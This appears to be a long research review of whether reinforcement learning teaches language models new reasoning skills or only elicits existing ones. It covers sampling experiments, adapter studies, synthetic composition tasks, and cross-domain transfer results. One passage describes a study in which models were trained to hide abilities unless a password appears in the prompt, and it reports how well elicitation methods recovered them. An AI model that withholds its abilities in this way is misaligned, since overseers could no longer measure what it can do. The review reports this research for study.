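Results on logic puzzles varied by type. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the starting model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and ProRL in 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. ProRL stayed ahead on three other types of puzzle at every number of attempts tried. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on those types may have taught the model to combine steps that it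 could previously do only some of the time, or to follow the answer format more reliably. Because the starting model, unlike ProRL, had not trained on these puzzles, they had already reworded the prompts and accepted more answer formats to make the comparison fair.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows coverage and prolonged training widens it, which would reconcile the two sides. The checkpoints in *The Invisible Leash* don't follow that order. During 300 steps of DAPO training on the same distilled model, coverage of AIME 2025 rose slightly and then fell below its starting level. On an Olympiad benchmark, the number of questions lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach the later stage, but ProRL trained for much longer and still had a net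 loss, so longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, samples many more rollouts per question instead of only adding steps.

### Sharpening the base model's distribution

If RL only makes likely solutions likelier, a sampling procedure should be able to do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from what they call the power distribution. If p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to a complete response y, the new probability is

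q(y) ∝ p(y)^α

where α is greater than 1, often 4. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Imagine a model that begins with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. A leads to six different responses with a probability of 10% each, and B always leads to the same one. With α = 4, the power distribution chooses B about 98% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is far greater than 6 × 0.1⁴. The corresponding low temperature chooses A about 84% of the time, since it compares only 0.6⁴ with 0.4⁴. The power distribution thus favours an opening that leads to one confident solution over an opening that leads to many doubtful ones.

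Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, because it covers every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and tending to keep the more probable versions. They report single-attempt results about as good as those from RL. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote mainly the parts where the model was uncertain and reached 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues reached 78.5% with the same model by training on correct answers. Measured from a fair baseline of about 64%, the gain from sampling would be roughly four-fifths of the gain from training, although the two studies used different set-ups.

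A direct comparison was much less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained three base models with GRPO and tested power sampling on the untrained versions. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18%, 19% and 27% of the gain from RL. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, against 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME, it brought no consistent improvement over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. One problem was that long responses often went wrong, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

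The choice of model probably explains much of the disagreement. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the power distribution beats a low temperature only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is extremely well suited to MATH-500. RL did considerably more than such sharpening for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

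### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang and colleagues then generated responses with the base model, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of token positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model (Qwen3-4B-Base) scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, so the substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain.

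Much of that came from how responses began. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start the same way raised its score to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. That part is clearly elicitation, because one fixed word contains no information about any particular problem. When the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's most likely token at each later disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%, so the remainder depended on the tokens the trained model chose at those points.

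The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. RL therefore need not reduce coverage, since most of the improvement in accuracy is possible with more varied responses.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found similar sparsity in four pairs of models. The trained model ranked a different token first at 1% to 4% of positions, and that token was usually the base model's second-ranked one. They conclude that RL selects among paths already available to the base model. They also replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, and recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly. This had to happen because they used greedy decoding, so the substitutions reproduced the trained model's output token for token. The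 experiment shows how few tokens differ, but not whether changing them required learning.

A few unusual choices can also be very improbable in combination. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a 2% rate of disagreement means 20 changed tokens. If the base model gave each of them a 30% chance, it would make all 20 choices about once in 30 billion attempts. Training could have taught the model which second choice to take, and when. An inserted token can also bring in knowledge from outside the base model. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) improved base models by letting a stronger reasoning model choose a few tokens, mostly early ones that set the plan. The plan can be the hard part of a problem even if it takes only a few words to state.

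### Small updates and few bits

Another approach is to measure how small a change to the model's parameters can reproduce the gain. Akgül and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen base model, to imitate an RL-trained model on 100 problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, RL had raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. An adapter with 0.04% as many parameters as the model reached 48.2%, or 96% of the gain. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that the single largest component of the change RL makes to the parameters captures most of its effect on reasoning. Both methods start from a finished RL run, so they show that the change is compact but don't show that it was easy to find. The adapter also still has 688,000 parameters, which could hold 11 million bits at 16 bits each.

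Akgül and colleagues also tried to improve the base model without an RL run. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples 20 responses to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solves. It then trains an adapter on the tokens where the model was uncertain, making them more likely if they came from correct responses and less likely if they came from wrong ones. For each of four Qwen2.5 models, this recovered between 82% and 103% of the best RL-trained version's gain on MATH-500, at a cost of $4 to $25 per model.

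The low baselines weaken this comparison. ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 37.4% to 67.4%, but a good prompt achieves about the same final score without training. For this model, ReasonMaxxer and RL may have produced similar scores largely because both repaired the same fault. ReasonMaxxer is also similar to RL, since it weights responses by the same advantages as GRPO. Its results show that a small, fixed set of responses can be enough, but those responses still carried information about which answers were right.

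*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reduces the number of trained parameters much further. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, too few to store much of a new skill, so this result is stronger evidence of elicitation than an adapter can provide. However, the percentages are for fine-tuning in general, not RL for reasoning.

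*Bits That Count* measures how much information a model takes from training examples, using Donoway and colleagues' excess description length. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach much of its best performance. Teaching a comparable ability took orders of magnitude more bits. In controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. This is the most promising way to separate elicitation from learning without choosing a number of attempts, but it would have to be adapted to rewards before it could measure how much each contributes to an RL gain.

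Researchers have also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it writes. If steering alone improves a model's reasoning, the model must already have had the ability. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Venhoff and others, who concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours that the base model already has. But steering can also fail to bring out an ability that a model is known to have. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Fine-tuning was the most effective method and worked examples helped moderately, but steering was not effective.

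The methods differ greatly in how much they take from a trained model or from known answers:

| Method | What it uses besides the base model | Test | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | nothing | MATH-500, three models | 18–27% |
| Opening with "Alright" | one word typical of the trained model | AIME, Qwen3-4B | 35% |
| Borrowing about 4% of tokens | the trained model at every step | AIME, Qwen3-4B | 90.5% |
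| Adapter with 0.04% of parameters | the trained model's responses | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96% |
| ReasonMaxxer | correct answers to a set of problems | MATH-500, four Qwen2.5 models | 82–103% |

Only the first two rows are good evidence that an ability was already easy to elicit. The other methods recover more, but each also gives the model information it could have learned from.

### One success in a thousand attempts

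Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and RL raises that to one in two. Under a definition that allows several thousand attempts, training elicited the ability, but under one that allows only 100, training taught it. The practical difference is large either way, because the base model needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that automatically, so for programming the latent ability may be available with more computation. Without such a check, the ability is nearly useless, since a majority vote would return a common wrong answer.

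The gap between the two models grows on longer tasks. If each puzzle were an independent trial at the success rates for hard graph colouring, the ProRL model would solve ten in a row about 66% of the time. The starting model would do so less than once in a billion tries, although it can solve each puzzle when given enough attempts. Checking each solution before moving on would remove most of that difference, but many tasks can't be checked partway through.

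If the untrained model rarely solves a question, RL may never sample a correct solution during training. A training run that goes through its questions ten times, with 16 rollouts per question each time, samples 160 responses to each question. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 15% chance of appearing in those 160, so for most such questions there is no success to reinforce. The untrained model could already solve these questions with enough attempts, but if it can solve them reliably after training, most of the improvement must have come from generalising from other questions.

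## Experiments in which the skill is missing beforehand

Even many attempts before RL can't fully show what a model like Qwen could already do, because its pretraining data are secret. Researchers can remove much of that doubt by inventing a task, teaching the model only part of what it needs, and testing whether RL supplies the rest. However, invented tasks are simple, and most of these experiments use small models.

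### Two functions taught separately

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first worked out the output of single functions with the definitions in view. The researchers then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its own correct responses, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the RL stage, the model saw only the names and received a reward for giving the correct output when one function was applied to the result of another. The tests used functions that had not appeared in RL.

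One test problem asks for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function comes first:

func_2 removes the vowels: htoek → htk

func_14 doubles every letter: htk → hhttkk

func_10 alternates lower and upper case: hhttkk → hHtTkK

Before RL, the model alternated the case but skipped the other two functions, answering hToEk. A copy trained with RL on single functions left out the doubling and answered hTk. A copy trained with RL on pairs of functions answered correctly, although none of its RL training problems combined three functions.

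RL on pairs raised accuracy on three-function problems from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%, but accuracy on three-function problems stayed near zero. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after RL but rarely solved problems that needed both. Practice on combinations therefore seems to matter. The training method also seems to matter. When Yuan and colleagues used the same pairs for rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on a model's own correct responses, the model reached only 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% with RL.

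Extra attempts did not help the untrained model catch up on the deeper problems. On problems with five functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as it did on the benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues suspect that those benchmarks left the models little to learn from RL, because the base models could already solve most of the questions.

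It is less certain that the model lacked the ability to combine functions at the start. Given enough attempts, it could already solve many two-function problems, so RL had successes to reinforce. Llama had also been trained on a lot of code, which is full of nested functions, and the fine-tuning on single functions may have taught it to stop after one. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) similarly object in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that RL may have amplified patterns of composition from pretraining. But a habit of stopping after one function can't be the whole explanation, since rejection fine-tuning on pairs should have broken it too.

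The new skill also weakened as problems combined more functions. The model's 64% on two-function problems is the score it would get if it applied each function correctly 80% of the time. At that rate it would have solved 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function ones, but it solved only 30% and 15%. Part of the shortfall may come from functions that lengthen the string and make the next step harder.

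Yuan and colleagues also tested the model on Countdown, a puzzle that involves reaching a target number using each given number at most once. For example, 95, 14 and 18 make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning solved 17% of three-number problems. RL on single string functions raised that to 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, though neither run contained any Countdown problems. A model without the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. The string training evidently helped, but a model that starts at 17% can already combine numbers some of the time, so this part of the result fits elicitation as well as learning.

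When models are trained with RL on Countdown itself, they learn some kinds of solution better than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree of sub-calculations. After RL, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and produced tree shapes they had not seen before. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and stayed weak on trees that branch mainly to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), even compared with other trees of the same depth.

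### When no attempt succeeds

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports the opposite result from a similar experiment. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by fine-tuning, to do arithmetic on 11 numbers with scrambled names. RL on chains of three to five such problems, each using the answer to the one before, brought no improvement. When the fine-tuning data included chains of two, the same RL worked well. The paper notes that this is in tension with the string experiment. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues began RL with the shortest possible combinations, which their model sometimes solved, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with longer chains that theirs may never have completed.

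Qu tested that explanation with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. After fine-tuning on each operation alone, three small models performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then gave all three the same GRPO training and repeated the experiment with copies that had also seen 100 worked examples of mixed problems.

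| Model | Mixed examples | Before RL: pass@1, pass@64 | After RL: pass@1, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4%, 18.0% | 45.2%, 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | none | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 4.6%, 7.3% | 31.1%, 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | none | 0%, 0% | 47.6%, 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8%, 63.3% | 97.9%, 99.1% |

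The two Qwen models had every component and still learned nothing without the mixed examples. Gemma, a small Google model, seems to be an exception, but Qu found that before RL it had solved six of its 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, or roughly one success in 20,000 attempts. At that rate, there is a nearly two-in-three chance that the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would include no success. Before RL, the model almost never produced the combination; afterward, it did so reliably on about half of the problems. "Learning" seems the right word for that change, even though the starting probability was not quite zero.

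Testing the components separately can also mislead. Qu trained some copies on F alone and then on 300 mixed problems. These copies used G correctly in some complete solutions but scored close to zero when asked for G by itself. Someone who had tested only G would have concluded that they lacked it.

Clay and colleagues' film-line experiment shows how much the starting probability matters within one model. They fine-tuned copies of four models on movie quotes, one in five of which was the target line, then trained each original and its copy with the same all-or-nothing reward.

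| Model | Original: before → after RL | Copy taught the line: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

The small models could learn the line once it was common enough, so their size had not held them back. The edit-distance reward took the original Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. But every model that started at zero stayed at zero under both rewards, including the copies trained to avoid the line. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviours with vanishing support in the base model, but their results on the film line show only that such rewards help with rare behaviours.

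A model that sometimes succeeds may still not find a better method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used two kinds of arithmetic problem. In the first, the model applies a series of steps to a known number, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In the second, it recovers an unknown starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards from the result. They taught one model only the backward method. RL on longer problems raised its accuracy on the second kind from 38.9% to 96.0%, but its accuracy on the first kind went from 11.9% to 11.6%. The model already solved some problems of the first kind, so it was earning rewards, but it never learned to work forwards. A model taught both methods learned to match the method to the problem, and its overall accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%.

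### Rewarding the steps of one solution

Clay and colleagues carried the idea of a denser reward over to mathematics with a single AIME question. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors:

(3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0

The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include x = y = 0, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

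Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in 3.9% of 128 attempts. RL that rewarded only the final answer raised this to 10.2%. The researchers then had a larger model read each response and give partial credit for five milestones: setting up the algebra, relating x to y, applying the limits, counting the pairs for one factor and subtracting the duplicate. The credits rose from 0.05 for the first milestone to 0.25 for the last. An answer of 118, a near miss, earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. With this reward, accuracy reached 92.2%.

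The result is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The researchers built the milestones from a known solution to the question they used for both training and testing, so the reward supplied much of the content, including, in effect, the fact that there was a duplicate to subtract. Someone who already has the solution could also train the model on it directly. The experiment did not test whether the model got better at other equations.

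The ability was not missing either, since a model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Qwen2-7B started from a similar rate on the film line and reached 99.9% with the all-or-nothing reward, so a low starting probability doesn't fully explain why the final-answer reward had so little effect here.

The copy that the researchers had trained to avoid the right answer stayed at zero accuracy even with credit for the steps. But its average reward climbed to about 0.6, the reward for completing all five milestones or for answering 118. It had probably relearned most of the derivation but still did not give the right final number.

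Step rewards brought a much smaller gain where they covered many problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which, so a program could check every step of any solution. Adding credit for correct steps raised accuracy on the hardest problems by 4 to 5 points.

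### Shortcuts made from short chains

Abdulsalam and colleagues went further in controlling what the model knew. They trained a small model from scratch on nothing but an invented grammar of 20 letters, in which each letter can expand into certain longer strings and those strings can contract back into the letter. Say that q expands to nd, s to iq, and a to qs. The string ndiq then contracts to a single letter in three steps:

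ndiq → qiq → qs → a

Pretraining consisted of random chains of such single steps, in both directions. In RL, the model received a long string and earned a reward if its chain ended in the right letter. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between were valid. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded the 256-token output limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

The model found two kinds of shortcut, neither of which was in its pretraining data. One merges successive steps, such as qiq → a, and the other makes independent changes at once, such as ndiq → qs. Because the grammar is fully known, the researchers could check every line the model wrote. RL first made the model better at single steps. Merged steps became common after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, while simultaneous changes came later. By the end, most of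 the merged steps were ones the model had used at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing shortcuts rather than finding them by chance each time.

Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. This is among the best evidence that RL can produce a procedure that the base model did not have. However, the problems are hard because of the space limit. With more space, the base model might have solved some of them step by step, although even on problems where a step-by-step solution did fit, it solved only 62.5% in 1,024 attempts.

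Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with the arithmetic of GRPO. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and that a certain shortcut appears in k₁ of the successes and k₀ of the failures. The push on that shortcut is then proportional to

k₁/n − k₀/(G − n)

Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and both failures. The share of successes with the shortcut minus the share of failures with it is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate both successes, including the one with the shortcut.

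The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, this time on simplifying logical circuits. They taught it the gates under meaningless names, one simplification at a time. RL again led the model to merge steps. Within 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Before RL, the fine-tuned model had rarely solved any of these circuits in 1,024 attempts.

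The model learned more than a list of memorised strings, but much less than logic in general. It applied its two required shortcuts correctly in all 42 cases, with new variable names each time. In seven of nine cases, it also applied a related shortcut that training had never called for, "X or (Y xor Y)" → X. This shortcut works because "Y xor Y" is always false, and the two trained shortcuts also removed a part with a constant value. The model had 11 opportunities to use "(X and Y) or X" → X, which rests on a different idea, but never did.

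### What pretraining has to supply

Whether the shortcuts appeared in the grammar experiment depended on the pretraining mixture. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight, ρ, that made contractions more likely whenever one was possible. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 when ρ is 1 and 4/7 when ρ is 4. A higher ρ gives the model more contractions in total and more in a row. Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably developed shortcuts in RL, while models with a higher ρ developed them earlier and used them more.

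To find out which difference mattered, the researchers made a mixture with about as many contractions as ρ = 2 but fewer in a row. A model pretrained on it behaved much like one with ρ = 1. The model therefore had to see short runs of contractions, not just many single ones, and RL then compressed the runs. These runs are more than isolated components but less than the finished skill, which may be why models that know every component can still fail.

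Zhang and colleagues tested how far RL can take a model beyond its pretraining. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on word problems needing two to ten operations, then ran GRPO on problems of various lengths. A solution counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. These longer problems were not used in RL, and the base model had almost never solved them. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not have this effect.

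The researchers also varied how much a model had seen of a particular setting. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When the school setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL did not improve the model on it, even though half of the RL problems used that setting. With 1%, all of it two-operation problems, RL extended the skill to problems with 20 operations. The necessary exposure can therefore be small and simple. The 1% threshold is specific to this set-up, though, and a larger model trained on far more text would see many more examples at the same percentage.

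Mid-training can supply part of what is missing. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute for training on the 11-to-14-operation problems between further text prediction and RL. Using only a fifth of the compute for RL gave the best accuracy per attempt on problems of that length. On the longer problems, using four-fifths for RL worked better, and a combination of the two methods beat RL alone by 10.8 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) also argues for teaching such skills early. It cites a model that saw only error-free solutions in pretraining, after which post-training was too late to teach it to correct mistakes.

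### From small models to large ones

These experiments establish that RL can teach a language model to combine steps in ways it could not in practice before. They don't show how often this happens when a company trains a large model. A frontier model's training data includes almost every elementary operation in mathematics and programming, along with a great many combinations of them. Such a model is therefore probably better placed to compose skills than one that has learned two operations on digits, but more of what RL appears to add may also have been present before RL.

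Artificial tasks also leave out much of the difficulty of real ones. A string problem states which functions to apply and in what order. To prove a theorem, a model has to choose the steps itself from a vast number of possibilities, and usually nobody can list the components beforehand.

Results from larger models are mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained ordinary problems so that each one needed the answer to the one before, and trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs. On chains of three, the smallest model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after RL on the separate problems. The largest scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. The models trained on separate problems could already solve many of these chains, so the gain is partly in reliability. Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied models of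 up to 32 billion parameters that write programs to transform grids. They found that a handful of fine-tuning examples with no shortcut to the answer taught the models to combine operations, and that RL preserved this ability but never extended it to deeper combinations.

AI systems have produced mathematics that no training text contained. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The algorithm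 refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, until then a widely used assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time.

Recall cannot explain results like these, but a finished proof doesn't show which training stage made it possible. Pretraining may have supplied the methods and RL the persistence to carry them through, or RL may have taught new ways of combining them. A model that very rarely succeeds can also prove a theorem if it searches long enough, because only one attempt has to pass the proof checker. To separate these contributions, a company would have to give copies of the model saved before and after RL the same open problem, computing budget and checker.

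## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Training on the circle problem alone raised a small model's scores on school science questions. Such transfer would be valuable because a program can check answers in mathematics far more easily than in most other subjects.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models and ran a controlled experiment on the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy with GRPO on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They fine-tuned another copy on solutions to the same problems by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Both copies improved at mathematics, but their scores on other subjects differed:

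| Test | What it covers | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HEAD-QA | healthcare exams | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| CoQA | questions about a passage | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
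| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval | spotting made-up information | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

To score transfer, Huan and colleagues compare the gains outside mathematics with the gains in it. For each test they compute

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average these gains within each group of tests, and then

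transferability index = 100 × (average gain in the group) / (average gain in mathematics)

One group contains the four other reasoning tests, from GPQA to HEAD-QA, and the other contains the last four tests in the table. An index above zero means positive transfer.

Dividing each gain by the score before training gives most of the weight to tests on which the model started badly. After RL, the relative gain was 5.11 on ACPBench but 0.35, 0.37 and 0.07 on the other three reasoning tests. The published scores give an index of about 84 for the group (the paper reports 79.6), or 15 if ACPBench is left out.

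The low starting score on ACPBench is also doubtful, since 10.7% is worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same base model at 54.3% before training and 66.1% after similar RL. With their starting score, the index would be about 14. CoQA has a similar effect on the other group's index, which is 29 with CoQA and 5 without it.

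The index doesn't show an advantage for RL on the reasoning tests. The paper prints 68.6 for the fine-tuned copy, but applying the formula to the published scores gives about 86. RL's clear advantages were in programming and on the last four tests.

### Why RL seemed to transfer better

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. SFT, which trains the model to imitate another model's writing, changes it more than RL does. They measured the change in token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On IFEval, it was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after one version of SFT. When they asked for a resignation email, the RL model wrote one, while an SFT model discussed the instructions repeatedly for more than 3,000 tokens.

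This is a good explanation of why RL did less damage. It doesn't explain the gains, since a model that barely changes should mostly keep the abilities it had.

The survey of published models is less convincing than it looks. All nine fine-tuned models had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests, and five of the six RL models had a positive one. But seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from instruction-tuned versions, while every RL model started from a pretrained one. Qwen2.5-7B scores 47.4% on IFEval before instruction tuning and 80.0% after it, so the fine-tuned models' scores had much further to fall.

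The controlled experiment avoids that problem, but later work suggests it gave SFT too little training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. After one pass through the data, transfer was weak, as in the earlier study. After eight passes, scores had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA, from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 54.7% to 72.8% on HaluEval. Scores on several tests fell before they recovered, so a short run could end when scores were near their lowest. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse.

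Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to the amount of data as a reason for the gap between SFT and RL, since SFT often trains on only one response to each question. When they used as many responses for SFT as for RL, about 138,000, SFT transferred about as well. SFT on a mixture of 90% responses from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model did better than RL. Making that mixture requires an RL run, so it is not a full replacement for RL, but the result shows that imitation can transfer.

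### The same problems with opposite effects

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' data. The Gemma model was already instruction-tuned. Each run used GRPO for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 responses per problem.

| Test | Qwen: before → after | Change | Gemma: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
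| MATH-500 | 75.5% → 87.4% | +11.9 | 80.9% → 82.9% | +2.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% → 23.6% | +2.6 | 24.4% → 21.0% | −3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4% → 47.3% | +4.9 | 38.1% → 35.9% | −2.2 |
| ACPBench | 54.3% → 66.1% | +11.8 | 69.3% → 65.0% | −4.3 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0% → 63.5% | +13.5 | 76.5% → 68.1% | −8.4 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | −8.2 | 43.3% → 52.6% | +9.3 |
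| CoQA | 11.8% → 53.6% | +41.8 | 52.3% → 78.6% | +26.3 |
| IFEval | 66.2% → 59.6% | −6.6 | 69.3% → 68.1% | −1.2 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14.

Their different starting points may explain part of this. Gemma began 15 points ahead of Qwen on ACPBench and 26 points ahead on MC-TACO, and after training the models were within five points of each other on both. Some of Qwen's transfer could therefore reflect abilities that Gemma already had from instruction tuning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen also gained on GPQA, where it started ahead.

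Scores on the same test can also rise in one run and fall in another, even when both start from the same model. IFEval and HaluEval scores rose slightly in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, but each fell by almost seven points when Cheng and colleagues trained the same base model on nearly the same problems. The two runs reached very different scores on AIME 2024, 55.7% and 33.1%, so chance can't be the only difference between them. A change of a few points on one test is weak evidence of transfer in either direction.

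Some losses come from habits rather than missing ability. One ToolUse question asks for five facts about axolotls, which requires a single tool call. The untrained Qwen made the call and stopped. The trained model made the same correct call but kept working, which is often useful in a mathematics problem. It invented further interaction with the tool and repeated the call, so the scorer marked it wrong.

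### Fewer strategies per question

Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming before and after training. They sampled 16 responses per question from each version. A language model described the strategy behind each response and then grouped the responses by strategy. An algebraic derivation and a search through all cases counted as different strategies, but responses that differed only in notation or by a calculation error counted as the same one.

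The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. The untrained model used three strategies across its 16 responses. The trained model always used the same one of those three, which is based on binary search.

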